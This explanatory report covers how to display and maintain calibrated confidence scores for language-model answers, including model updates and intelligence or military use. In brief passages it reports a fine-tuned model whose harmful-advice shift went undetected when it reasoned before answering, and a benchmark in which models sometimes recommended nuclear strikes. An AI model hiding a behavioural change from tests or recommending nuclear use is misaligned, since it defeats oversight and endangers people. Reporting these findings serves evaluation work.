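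Coloured phrases raised trust from 2.63 to 3.31 on the seven-point scale in the first experiment and from 2.75 to 3.67 in the second. Greater trust in a system whose reply is half wrong is reasonable if the system correctly flags its own errors. The system did so in these experiments because the researchers had set the scores by hand or derived them from an error-free version of the reply, which a product doesn't have. Do and colleagues measured only ratings, so their study can't show whether the colours helped anyone find more errors.

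Lowering people's trust in a model doesn't always change what they do with its output. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) built a tool that splits a model's answer into claims and marks those that the source papers don't support. Twenty-six researchers edited text written by a language model, once with this tool and once with ordinary citations. They trusted the model less when they used the tool, but they didn't change its text any more than they did with ordinary citations. Editing was demanding and time was short, so they kept the model's wording despite their doubts.

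People may also benefit from a format without noticing it. *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024) compared raw probabilities, calibrated probabilities and calibrated frequencies, which express a score as a number of cases out of a total. People who saw frequencies appeared to adjust their reliance better than the others, but they did not feel they understood the model's uncertainty any better. In the study by Kim and colleagues, the first-person hedges that improved accuracy most also made people least willing to use the assistant.

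A preference survey would therefore have favoured coloured phrases and rejected first-person hedges, although only the hedges have been linked to better answers. A team should use preference only to choose among designs that lead to equally good decisions. Preference still affects whether people keep using the display, and asking about it is a good way to find practical faults, such as cluttered text or a red-to-green scale that colour-blind readers can't use.

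### How differently people read the same word

Readers differ in the probability they attach to words such as "likely", which is a drawback of using these words for an imprecise score, even though their own imprecision makes them seem suited to it. Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, asked 94 people what probability a speaker had in mind when using each of 14 phrases. As a group, people put the phrases in a consistent order, but individuals vary much more. According to the review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, one person may take "likely" to mean a chance of at least 50% and another at least 75%, even if each is fairly consistent over time.

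The meaning of a word like "likely" also depends on the subject of the answer. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, the public's numbers for "likely" ranged from below 10% to 100%. Ten of the 19 professional forecasters put it at 50% or less, and one thought "likely" could describe a situation in which 8 of 100 slopes would avalanche. The low numbers may be due to how alarming even a 10% chance of setting off an avalanche is. Readers could similarly interpret "likely correct" differently under a drug dose than under a film title.

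Readers also tend to underestimate the high probabilities that extreme words stand for and overestimate the low ones, according to the *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, written for European food-safety experts. Giving readers a table that converts the words into numbers helped only slightly. Putting the number next to the word works better. *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes* cites an experiment with 1,202 people in which words with numerical ranges, or ranges alone, conveyed the intended probability significantly better than words alone. Official vocabularies, which fix a range for each word, rely on readers seeing or remembering that range.

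If a display needs words, a short scale is safest. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) notes that across studies people agree reasonably well on what five phrases mean: "very likely", "likely", "possible", "unlikely" and "very unlikely". In *Verbal probabilities*, people who were better with numbers interpreted the words more as official guidelines intend, although the correlation was modest (0.25).

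The software, not the model, should choose the word, based on the corrected score. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, collected the average probabilities people assign to 115 phrases and used them to score language models' answers. On one set of school mathematics problems, the scores based on GPT-4o's phrases separated right answers from wrong ones worse than chance. Models often used "possible" to express much less doubt than people take it to mean.

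A model can also change a hedge when it rewrites a text. Belem and colleagues gave ChatGPT two passages in which scientists called a claim "probable" and asked for headlines. ChatGPT used "conclude" in the headline for the claim that humans are the main cause of climate change, but "suggest" and "possible" in the headline for a false claim linking vaccines and autism. The model's estimate of whether each claim was true had changed the strength of the wording. A team that uses hedges should therefore insert them as fixed text after the model has finished writing.

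Labels such as "high confidence" also omit the number a reader needs to apply their own cut-off. A reader who needs a 90% chance of being right might accept the top band of the invented set if it is marked "high", but not if marked "about 8 in 10".

### No finer than the test data

Most of the people Warren and colleagues interviewed preferred percentages, which seemed more exact than labels. That apparent exactness can mislead, since a reader can't tell whether "82%" is based on 60 test answers or 60,000. The number of graded answers in a band of scores limits how precise a score a team can justify showing. If answers in a band are right about 80% of the time, showing single percentage points requires a margin of error of half a point, which takes about 24,600 graded answers. About 250 are enough for a margin of five points, which allows steps of ten.

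Neighbouring levels must also differ by more than chance would explain. If their margins of error are m₁ and m₂, the margin for the difference between them is

√(m₁² + m₂²)

In the invented set, the corrected scores of 82% and 60% differ by 22 points, with a margin of error of about 6. The scores of 60% and 48% differ by 12 points, with a margin of error of about 11, which is barely enough to justify showing them as separate levels.

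Merging the two lower bands gives 400 answers, of which 228, or 57%, are right, with a margin of 5 points. The assistant could then show "about 8 in 10" and "about 6 in 10". The AUC falls only from 0.66 to 0.65, and the Brier score rises only from 0.186 to 0.187. At the costs used earlier, a reader would still check the same 400 answers, for the same total of 2,080. If a check cost 5 units instead of 2.5, a reader using the merged display would accept every answer, but the total would rise only from 2,780 to 2,800.

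A range such as "52–62%" also shows the margin, but readers may think the chance that this particular answer is right varies within that range, when the range only reflects how many answers the team has graded. In Chen and colleagues' study of gig drivers, showing a range even increased trust in the estimate. It is simpler to round the score and let interested readers open the count behind it, such as "492 of 600 test answers".

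Rounding can't correct a score on a subject that the recalibration map doesn't cover, or help a reader who doesn't know what to do with the number. *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025), a compilation of design advice, recommends turning confidence into suggestions people can act on, and showing numbers where people expect statistical information. For example, the suggestion "Compare this date with the contract" may be more useful under a doubtful answer than any percentage.

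### Choosing a form

The table combines these findings. Its recommendations for short answers have more support than those for long ones, because no experiment described here has shown that highlights help readers catch more errors.

| Task and reader | What the test data support | Display |
|---|---|---|
| Short answer, general reader | Two or three clearly different levels | A rounded frequency, such as "about 8 in 10", with the caption |
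| Short answer, reader who works with probabilities and sets a personal cut-off | About 250 graded answers or more per level | A percentage in steps of ten, with the test count one click away |
| Short answer, reader who only decides whether to check | A reliable ranking, but uncertain percentages | "Check this answer" on the lowest-ranked answers, with no number |
| Conversation with no room for a separate mark | One tested cut-off | A fixed first-person hedge below the cut-off, tested in each language |
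| Long answer, reader with the source at hand | Scores that separate right from wrong phrases within an answer | Coloured phrases, each linked to the relevant passage |
| Long answer, scores tested only for the whole answer | One level per answer | One rounded score and links to the sources, with no highlights |
| Any answer where a single error would do serious harm | Any precision | A request to check every answer, with no mark of high confidence |

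## Keeping the score valid when the model is updated

Every number on a confidence display comes from a test of one system, meaning a model version with its prompt, settings and documents. If any of these changes, the displayed scores can become wrong, even if the answers improve. Such changes are frequent; for example, Anthropic released five versions of its Opus model between February and September 2026, as Guo (2026) notes in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, an audit of language models as reviewers of scientific papers.

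### What can change, and who changes it

If a new version of the model gets more answers right, a recalibration map fitted on the old version will produce scores that are too low. The spread of the scores can also change, for example if the new version is more cautious and gives its highest score to fewer answers.

The meaning of a given score can also change when the model is updated. Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2023), in *What Lies Beneath?*, studied two versions of a face-recognition model that searches a database of old photographs and gives each candidate a confidence score. At the same 50% cut-off, the old version returned an average of 378 candidates per search and the new version returned 20.

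Finally, a team can lose access to the data it uses to compute its score. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 returned the probabilities of up to 20 candidate tokens at each position, while GPT-5 returned none. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 return at most five, and only in some configurations. Five are usually enough for a question with four options, but not for sorting complaints into a dozen categories. A team that relies on token probabilities should keep a second score ready, such as stated confidence, with its own tested calibration map.

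An announced version change is the easiest to handle, because the team can test the new version before switching to it. A silent change happens behind a model name that stays the same. Some names always point to the latest release, while others include a date and should stay fixed. But Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* that even behind a fixed name, a provider may change its software or hardware, or serve a compressed model to save money. The hidden instructions that come with a model can also change, as happened three times in 2025 to Grok, the chatbot on the social network X.

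The team itself makes other changes when it edits the prompt or the collection of documents the assistant searches. In Sánchez's audit, adding irrelevant documents reduced the accuracy of even the answers that Fable 5 scored highest, while their mean confidence hardly changed.

### A better model with a worse display

Suppose the provider replaces the model behind the hypothetical assistant, and the team reruns its 1,000 test questions. The new version answers 800 correctly, up from 720, and gives its highest score to half as many answers as the old one did.

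| Raw score | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Score displayed by the old map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 300 | 291 | 97% | 82% |
| 80% | 500 | 425 | 85% | 60% |
| 60% | 200 | 84 | 42% | 48% |
| All | 1,000 | 800 | 80% | 64% on average |

The new version is more accurate, and its scores discriminate better, with an AUC of 0.79 instead of 0.66. Its raw scores are also fairly well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.07. But the software still applies the old map, which worked well for an overconfident model and makes the new one look far less reliable than it is. The ECE of the displayed scores is 0.3 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.06, or 0.18.

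The next table uses the same costs as before (10 for accepting a wrong answer, 2.5 for a check), so the reader checks every answer with a displayed score below 75%.

| Version and map | Answers checked | Wrong answers accepted | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version with its own map | 400 | 108 | 2,080 |
| New version with the old map | 700 | 9 | 1,840 |
| New version with a refitted map | 200 | 84 | 1,340 |

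The reader is still better off than before the update, but saves only 240 of the 740 units that the new version could save. The shortfall comes entirely from the 500 answers in the middle band, which are right 85% of the time but are shown with 60% confidence, so the reader checks them all. Showing the raw score would lead to the same decisions as the refitted map, with a total loss of 1,340 units. The team can't know that without grading the new answers, because following the raw score with the old version led to a loss of 2,530 units.

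The team wouldn't have noticed the problem from the Brier score of the displayed scores, which fell from 0.186 before the update to 0.160 after it, an apparent improvement. But showing "80%" under every answer would also give 0.160, so by this measure the old map cancels out the benefit of scoring each answer separately. With a refitted map, the Brier score would be 0.121.

### Evidence on confidence across versions

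Few studies have compared a model's confidence across versions. Hsiao asked models to judge whether a text was faithful to its source and to state their confidence, using the same 2,700 examples and prompt for every model. The ECE was 0.112 for GPT-4.1, 0.097 for GPT-5.2 and 0.127 for GPT-5.4. It rose from 0.084 for Claude Sonnet 4 to 0.091 for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.102 for Sonnet 4.6. Accuracy, averaged over faithful and unfaithful texts, stayed between 80.9% and 82.4% for all six models, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed these changes.

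Changing the prompt made a larger difference. When Hsiao told the models that they had been overconfident and asked them to argue both sides first, the ECE fell to 0.044 for GPT-4.1 but only to 0.091 for GPT-5.4. A team that had tuned this prompt on GPT-4.1 would have seen the error double after moving to GPT-5.4. However, Hsiao compared each version's own scores and did not test whether a calibration map fitted on one version works on another version's answers.

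The closest test of an outdated correction is *Continual Calibration* by Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026). Their software listed every option whose probability was above a cut-off, rather than showing one answer with a score. They set the cut-off so that the list would contain the right option 90% of the time, then kept it while fine-tuning small open models on one task after another. In the worst case, the share of lists that contained the right option fell from 92% to 61%, while the model's accuracy stayed within three points of its starting value. In another model, training on the sentiment of short texts reduced this share from 87% to 34% on an unrelated task, though accuracy on that task changed by only two points.

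Refitting the cut-off recovered most of the loss. On a sequence that mixed several kinds of task, the old cut-off lost 33.1 points. A cut-off refitted for each task on 200 graded examples lost 1.8 points, a single cut-off refitted on all the tasks together lost 5.6, and one refitted on the latest task alone lost 12.8. These figures show that a team can't infer from stable accuracy that its scores are still valid, but they don't predict the effect of a provider's next release, because the researchers updated the models themselves, in several steps.

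An update can raise average accuracy and still turn some right answers into wrong ones, and confidence may not reveal which ones. The 80 additional right answers in the invented set could come from 80 gains and no losses, or from 150 gains and 70 losses. In a real example from *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026), Qwen2.5 correctly chose the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, but its successor Qwen3 chose the howler monkey.

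They examined six updates of small open models to see whether the new model's confidence, or any of several measures of how much its probabilities had moved, would predict such losses. No signal was best for all tasks or all updates. On one set of multiple-choice questions, confidence had an AUC of 0.82 to 0.85 on the questions the old version got right, but only 0.59 to 0.63 on all questions. The drop makes sense, because low confidence indicates a likely error, and both versions get many of the same questions wrong. The lower figures are the relevant ones for a live product, where nobody knows which questions the old version would have answered correctly.

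Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old model. This clearly helped in only one of the three examples they describe, by 1.8 points on a set of at most 164 programming problems. A standing test on graded questions is a more reliable way to find the losses.

### Evidence on other behaviour

Researchers know more about how updates change models' answers than about how they change models' confidence. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) describes the best-known early case, in which Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found large changes on several tasks. Those models are long out of date, but the comparison included a useful control. When the researchers asked the same version again, its answers differed in 2.8% and 7.0% of cases,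 which showed how much difference to expect without an update.

Results have also changed under a single model name. Liu (2026), in *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, had GPT-4o repeatedly choose the better of two replies while a simple program learned which styles of reply GPT-4o preferred. In all eight runs in May 2026, the preferences learned on one kind of task strongly affected what the program learned on another. In June, with the same procedure and the same dated model name, the effect was exactly zero in all eight runs.

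Liu attributes the reversal to a silent update, but this is an inference. The requests went through a reseller, and the strong effect returned when Liu repeated the test through another reseller on 27 June. The first reseller may have switched models. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) offers a test for this. A technical fault is also possible, since a process with random choices should rarely give exactly zero eight times. Whatever the cause, someone who relied on the May result would have been wrong in June. But Liu measured preferences between replies, so the case is not evidence that confidence scores changed.

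The November 2026 audit of peer review provides stronger evidence, because Guo knew which model versions were answering. Models reviewed papers submitted to a machine-learning conference and rated each on a four-point scale. The share of papers rated favourably fell by 52 percentage points from Claude Opus 4.6 to Opus 5.5, on 183 randomly chosen papers, and by 53 points from Gemini 3.8 Flash to Gemini 4 Hydrogen, on 60 papers. Rewording the instructions changed a given model's share by at most 25 points. Telling the models that about 30% of submissions are accepted did not close the gap between the Opus versions.

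The two Opus versions still ranked 57 papers similarly, with a correlation of 0.73, although their shares of favourable ratings differed by 44 points. Guo measured verdicts, not confidence. If a confidence score shifted in the same way, its calibration would suffer much more than its AUC. Refitting the calibration map would repair most of the damage, but an old cut-off would fail badly. Guo concludes that thresholds on such ratings need to be retested against human decisions for each version.

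A newer release can also be worse at a task. In *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?*, Lee and Wang (2026) had models imitate survey respondents, and the newest of three Llama releases did worst on two of three measures. They use "calibration" to mean agreement with human survey data, which is unrelated to confidence.

Chauvin and colleagues looked for silent changes by checking 189 access points to language models every hour for more than four months. At the model-hosting companies Fireworks and Chutes, they detected nine likely changes among 14 access points (about 2.2 per access point per year) and 11 among 71 (about 0.8), respectively. Their method can't distinguish a new model from new software or hardware, and they did not measure whether the changes affected accuracy or calibration.

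### What users have to relearn

Users learn from experience when to trust a system, and an update can invalidate what they have learned. *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) calls an update compatible if it fits users' earlier experience. A more accurate system can make its users' decisions worse if it starts to fail in cases where they have learned to rely on it. On three high-stakes classification tasks, ordinary retraining did not produce compatible updates. The paper proposes penalising new errors during training, which produced updates that were more compatible and still improved accuracy.

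A team that buys access to a model can't retrain it this way, but can list the test questions that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. If many of these questions are about one topic, such as tax deadlines, the team should warn users who ask about it.

The form of the display affects how much users have to relearn after an update. Suppose the invented assistant shows "high", "medium" and "low" instead of numbers. Readers of the old version have learned to check "medium" answers, because only 60% of them are right. In the new version, 85% of the answers labelled "medium" are right. A reader who keeps the old habit pays 1,840, the same as with the outdated map. If the display gives the accuracy itself, a reader with a fixed cut-off only has to read the new number.

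Going back to the old version can cause just as much trouble. A reader who learned from the new version to accept "medium" answers would accept 120 more wrong ones, and the total cost would be 2,530 instead of 2,080.

Users can't be relied on to notice an update. In an experiment by Mohanty and colleagues, 252 people each ran eight searches with the two face-recognition models. The software chose a model at random for each search and displayed a confidence score next to every candidate. After every search but the first, participants said whether the model was the same as in the previous search. They were right 48.9% of the time. They reported a change 57% of the time when the model had changed and 62% of the time when it hadn't. The photo usually changed between searches, which may have made the models harder to compare.

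Participants still rated the new version as more accurate without knowing which one they were using. People may therefore adjust their trust to some extent without realising that anything has changed. It is unknown how far this applies to language models, because no known experiment has shown people a language model's confidence scores before and after an update.

Studies of other systems, as summarized in *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025), suggest that users often keep trusting a system after an update has made it worse, and that simply telling them about an update can help restore trust after a failure. Restored trust is only useful if the system deserves it, so an update notice should also tell users what to do differently.

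### Fixing the version and keeping a standing test

The team should request a dated model version instead of a name that always points to the latest release. The software should store the version, the prompt, the reasoning setting and the state of the document collection with every displayed score. If scores go wrong later, the team can find out when the problem began. Using a dated version only postpones the next change, because providers eventually retire old models.

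A standing test is a fixed set of questions with known answers that the team runs again after every change. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends such a set for research projects that use language models to label data, and recommends also running it on a schedule, such as every quarter. The rules for building the original test set also apply to the standing test. Finding the right answers is most of the work, and the team can reuse them, so each run requires grading only the model's new answers.

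The team should regularly replace some of the questions, because facts go out of date and a newer model may have seen the answers in training. In Guo's audit, Claude Opus 4.6 reported recognising 11 papers whose outcomes were already public. It rated all 11 favourably, when about five favourable ratings would have been expected.

Before relying on the test, the team should run it twice on the same version, which Kaplan calls a null test. If the two runs differ by three points, a later difference of three points is not evidence of an update. The reasoning setting has to match the product's, as in the first test. In Kaplan's experiments, a small model trained on harmful advice gave almost the same answers as it had before the training when it reasoned before answering, and the change appeared only with reasoning switched off. The change was in the model's willingness to behave badly rather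 than its confidence, but a confidence test could miss a change for the same reason.

Between full tests, the team can check cheaply for unannounced changes to the model. Chauvin and colleagues send the single letter "x" several times and record the probabilities of the reply's first token each time. They test whether the average probabilities differ from earlier ones by more than chance would explain. In experiments with small open models, this could detect a single step of additional training. Checking every hour would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $332 for repeating 100 algebra questions. But only 23% of the access points they could reach through one large gateway returned token probabilities. For the others, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that needs only the text of the replies. It uses prompts for which the model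 is nearly undecided between replies, so that even a small change to the model alters how often each reply appears.

These methods detect changes at the provider, but they don't show whether the scores are still right, and they miss changes to the team's own prompt or documents. Tracking the distribution of raw scores in live use can reveal both kinds of change, and nobody has to grade any answers. In the invented set, the share of answers marked 95% falls from 60% to 30%. The model could have become more cautious or less capable, or users could be asking harder questions. The team can't tell which from the drop alone, but each possibility is a reason to run the standing test.

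### Setting the alarm level

The alarm compares each displayed score with the accuracy in the new run. Both come from samples, so the team combines their margins of error in the same way as for two neighbouring levels of a display. The invented set gives these results, in percentage points:

| Displayed score | New accuracy | Difference | Margin | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 82% | 97% | +15 | 4 | Yes |
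| 60% | 85% | +25 | 6 | Yes |
| 48% | 42% | −6 | 12 | No |

The lowest band's accuracy may have fallen by as much as 18 points or risen by as much as 6, so the last row doesn't show that it is unchanged. Kaplan recommends reporting such limits whenever a test detects no change, so that readers don't assume the system is stable when the sample may have been too small to reveal a change.

An alarm is most urgent when a band's accuracy has crossed the level at which readers stop checking answers, which here is 75%. The middle band has done so, rising from 60% to 85%. The score displayed for the top band is also far too low, but readers accept those answers either way.

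A team that tests often will get false alarms. With a 95% margin, each band has a 5% chance of triggering an alarm when nothing has changed. If the team grades fresh questions every week and compares three bands, about seven weeks a year will have at least one false alarm. Making the margins 50% wider reduces that to about one false alarm every two or three years, but smaller changes then go unnoticed for longer. A sensible compromise is to use the wider margin for weekly checks and the ordinary one after a known update, when a change is more likely.

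### Refitting, withdrawing and telling users

Before an announced update, the team can run the new version on the test questions, fit a new map, check it on separate questions, and then switch the model and the map together. After a silent change, outdated scores are already on the screen, so the software should hide them as soon as the alarm goes off and show a note such as "score being retested" until the new map is ready.

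The team should fit the new map only to answers from the new version. Shihab and colleagues found 200 graded examples per task to be enough, which is a reasonable first target, although a display with several bands may need more. Refitting is enough if the bands are still in the right order and the AUC hasn't fallen. If a higher score now goes with lower accuracy, or the AUC is close to 0.5, the team needs a different source for the score. If the answers themselves have become worse on a subject where errors do serious harm, the team should return to the old version for as long as the provider offers it.

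The notice to users should appear next to the score and explain what they can do differently. For the invented assistant, it might read:

> We updated the assistant on 1 March. In our tests, about 85% of "medium" answers are now correct, up from 60%. You may not need to check all of them.

The team should then count how many "medium" answers readers still check. The refitted map reduces the cost from 1,840 to 1,340 only if readers stop checking those answers, and some may keep checking them out of habit after months with the old version.

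## Using confidence scores in intelligence and military staff work

Intelligence analysts and military staff officers write assessments for commanders and ministers who have to decide under uncertainty. Unlike most people who use an assistant, these analysts and officers have official terms for how likely something is and a separate rating, called "confidence", for how good the evidence is. They may therefore misread a model's confidence score that the public would understand.

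### The official terms

The American terms come from Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies. The British terms, called the Probability Yardstick, are in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

| US terms | US range | UK term | UK range |
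|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | Up to about 5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | About 10–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | About 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | About 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% | Likely or probable | About 55–75% |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | About 80–90% |
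| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | About 95% to just under 100% |

The American and British scales don't match exactly. A 42% chance is "unlikely" on the American scale and a "realistic possibility" on the British one. The American ranges share end points, so 80% could be either "likely" or "very likely". The British scale has gaps between its ranges and no term for 50%.

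American and British analysts both rate the basis of a judgment separately from its likelihood. American analysts consider the logic of the argument, the quantity and quality of the sources, and how well they understand the topic. British analysts give a rating of high, moderate or low after considering the information, the rigour of the analysis, and how complex and changeable the situation is. The US directive forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. A research note from the National Intelligence University reports that agencies have used confidence levels inconsistently because the directive did not define them.

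The difference between likelihood and confidence can affect whether a government acts. *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2017) describes how the director of the CIA briefed President George W. Bush in 2007 about a suspected nuclear reactor in Syria. Analysts were virtually certain that the reactor belonged to a weapons programme, but they could not find the programme's other parts, so the director reported the judgment with low confidence. Bush decided not to strike because his policy required reliable evidence of an imminent threat.

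### What "80% confident" can mean

A calibrated score of 80% means that about 80% of answers with that score are right. It doesn't measure how many sources support a particular answer or how good they are. An analyst who treats "80% confident" as equivalent to "high confidence" will assume that someone has weighed the evidence. A reader can also make the opposite mistake and dismiss a rigorous estimate because "50% confident" sounds like a sign of poor evidence. Friedman and Zeckhauser point out that an estimate of a 50% chance of winning an election can come from a rigorous study of a close race or from knowing nothing about it.

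The score is even harder to interpret if the answer states a likelihood. Suppose an assistant writes "An attack is likely" and the display adds "80% confident". The reader may think the chance of an attack is 80%, but the score refers to the whole statement, and a single attack or quiet week can't show whether that statement was right. The software should leave out the score whenever an answer states a likelihood, following the American rule against mixing confidence and likelihood.

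Experienced analysts also confuse likelihood with confidence. Irwin and Mandel (2022), in *Communicating uncertainty in national security intelligence*, asked analysts and other participants to turn statements with likelihood and confidence terms into numbers. The confidence terms moved the centre of the estimates more than they changed the range around it, although lower confidence should only widen the range. About a quarter of the analysts and more than half of the other participants also gave contradictory numbers for "likely" and "unlikely" when asked for a best estimate and its limits at separate points in the experiment.

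Converting the score into an official term doesn't solve the problem. In the invented set of 1,000 answers, the corrected score of 48% has a margin of error of 10 points, so the American term could be "unlikely", "roughly even chance" or "likely". The raw score of 95% would become "almost certain" in Britain, although only 82% of those answers are right. An official term also suggests that an analyst has made the judgment and applied the standards to it. A plain count, such as "492 of 600 test answers were right", avoids that impression. If analysts copy a model's percentage into a British product, the common standards of the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA) require them to explain what it means, as with any probability language outside the Yardstick.

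### Numbers and risky decisions

The usual argument against percentages in this field is that they make a guess look rigorous. The UK government gives this reason for using words instead, and a 2015 memorandum from the US Defense Intelligence Agency ruled out using percentages to express likelihood. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested whether numbers make officials bolder.

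In one experiment, 208 officials at the US National War College read three fictional proposals: a hostage rescue, a drone strike and aid to local forces. Each proposal had an optimistic, a neutral and a pessimistic version. Some officials read the estimates in words, such as "very likely", and the others read percentages, such as 80%. They then used a seven-point scale to rate their support for acting. Another 199 officials, at a second military college, judged only the neutral version of the hostage rescue, and 1,458 members of the public took the full survey online.

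| Participants | Proposals | Change in support with numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 208 officials | All | −0.10 (p = .49) |
| The same officials | Neutral hostage rescue only | −0.92 (p = .03) |
| 199 other officials | Neutral hostage rescue only | −0.81 (p < .001) |
| 1,458 members of the public | All | −0.45 (p < .001) |

Numbers did not make officials more willing to act. The paper also concludes that numbers make decision-makers more cautious, but only the public showed this effect across all three proposals. Among officials, the evidence comes from a single scenario. In the second group of officials, numbers also raised support for waiting for more information, from 3.14 to 4.11.

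The paper does not identify the cause, but part of it may be that readers can calculate a combined probability from percentages but not from words. In the neutral version, the hostages were "likely" to be in the building (65%), and if they were, special forces were "very likely" to bring them out alive (80%). Multiplying the percentages gives a 52% chance of success, which is much less reassuring than "likely" followed by "very likely". The same could happen with an assistant's answer that depends on several uncertain facts, although the experiment used estimates about events, not a model's confidence in its own answers.

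Numbers worked less well when officials had to produce them. In a second experiment, participants estimated the chances that 35 statements about world affairs were true, using either percentages or seven set phrases. The officials' Brier scores were 14% worse with percentages, mainly because they chose more extreme values. The format made no significant difference among the better-performing half of participants. A review screen that asks analysts for their own judgment before showing the model's answer could therefore offer a short list of terms instead of a box for a percentage.

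### How sure officials are of themselves

An officer who sees a model's score compares it with their own opinion, so the display's effect also depends on how well calibrated that opinion is. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, collected 63,130 estimates from 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. Statements they gave a 90% chance of being true were true 57% of the time. Estimates in words were not much better, as 32% of the statements they called "almost certain" were false.

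The officials could tell more likely statements from less likely ones, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit. Their average Brier score was 0.280, worse than the 0.250 they would have scored by answering "50%" to everything. More than two thirds of them scored worse than 0.250.

Displaying confidence scores could lead officers to overrule a model that is better calibrated than they are. In the income study by Ma and colleagues, people given calibration feedback more often sided with whichever was more confident, themselves or the model. An officer who does the same and is 90% sure will reject a contrary answer with a well-tested score of 80%, even if the officer is right little more than half the time when that confident.

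A short briefing can reduce overconfidence. Friedman gave some participants a page explaining that earlier groups had been overconfident, with a graph of those groups' results. Participants spent an average of two minutes on the page, and their Brier scores averaged 0.274, compared with 0.291 for those who did not see it (lower is better). That is a useful improvement for two minutes of reading, but they would still have scored better, at 0.25, by answering "50%" every time.

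The survey collected quick answers, not finished assessments. Friedman cites an analysis of 1,514 real forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, which were underconfident on the whole. Review by colleagues may remove the overconfidence seen in the survey, or even overcorrect it. Officers who use a display alone and in a hurry are working in conditions closer to those of the survey.

### Words, numbers and shading

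In Irwin and Mandel's experiments, the analysts were about evenly split between preferring words and preferring numbers, while most of the other participants preferred numbers. Most people in both groups found numbers more informative. A display for analysts can therefore include the number, though some may not like it.

If numerical scores are unacceptable, better verbal probability terms may help. *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2015) found that readers understood such terms better when their numerical ranges were based on evidence of how people use the words than when the ranges came from official lists.

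Shading does not seem to avoid the problem. Dhami, Witt and De Werd (2025), in *Visualizing versus verbalizing uncertainty in intelligence analysis*, showed 62 Dutch analysts and officer cadets a chart of people linked to an insurgent group. Each link used a word, the darkness of the line or its thickness to show how likely the person was to be a member. Participants' estimates followed the intended probabilities better with words than with thickness, and about as well with darkness as with words. In all three formats, estimates varied widely between participants. Participants also did not fully follow the official meanings of the words. The researchers deliberately gave no key to the shading, so a display with a key might do better.

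Much of this evidence comes from people outside the profession. Of Irwin and Mandel's 1,105 participants, 41 were analysts. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser had 407 officials and 3,017 members of the public. The main exception is Friedman's survey of 1,894 officials. None of these studies showed officials a language model's confidence score, and the experiments on such scores described earlier mostly used students, crowd workers and other lay participants.

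Work on AI in this setting has concentrated on what officials want. *Communicating trust and uncertainty in AI-enriched intelligence*, a report on British practice, found that decision-makers were more willing to trust insights from AI when other kinds of sources supported them. It recommends that PHIA write guidance with standard terms for describing the uncertainty of these insights. *Addressing uncertainty in LLM outputs for trust calibration* (2025) calls for visual conventions to mark uncertainty in summaries by language models. None of this shows that a score improves an analyst's decisions. A staff that already has an assistant should ask the supplier whether any percentage it shows comes from token probabilities, stated confidence or repeated answers, and which questions the supplier tested it on.

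### How consistent models are in simulated crises

A score based on repeated answers has a particular weakness when the question is what a government should do. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which newer releases have since replaced. Specialists in international relations wrote 151 fictional scenarios, which the researchers turned into 9,514 prompts by changing the country and adding framing sentences. Each model answered every prompt five times, with the options in random order.

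In the escalation scenarios, the models could recommend doing nothing, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear weapons. A model's five answers all agreed on only 43% of these prompts, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 72% for Gemini. On 24%, the model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

In one example, Llama 4 Maverick recommended a conventional threat in four runs and conventional force in the fifth. A display based on agreement would mark the threat "80% confident". That number means only that the model would probably recommend the threat again. It is not the chance that the threat would work or a rating of the evidence.

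High agreement among a model's answers does not show that its advice is good. Gemini gave the most consistent answers on escalation, but it also recommended using nuclear weapons most often, in 1.9% of its answers. The benchmark has no correct answers or human answers for comparison, so nobody can use it to calibrate a confidence score.

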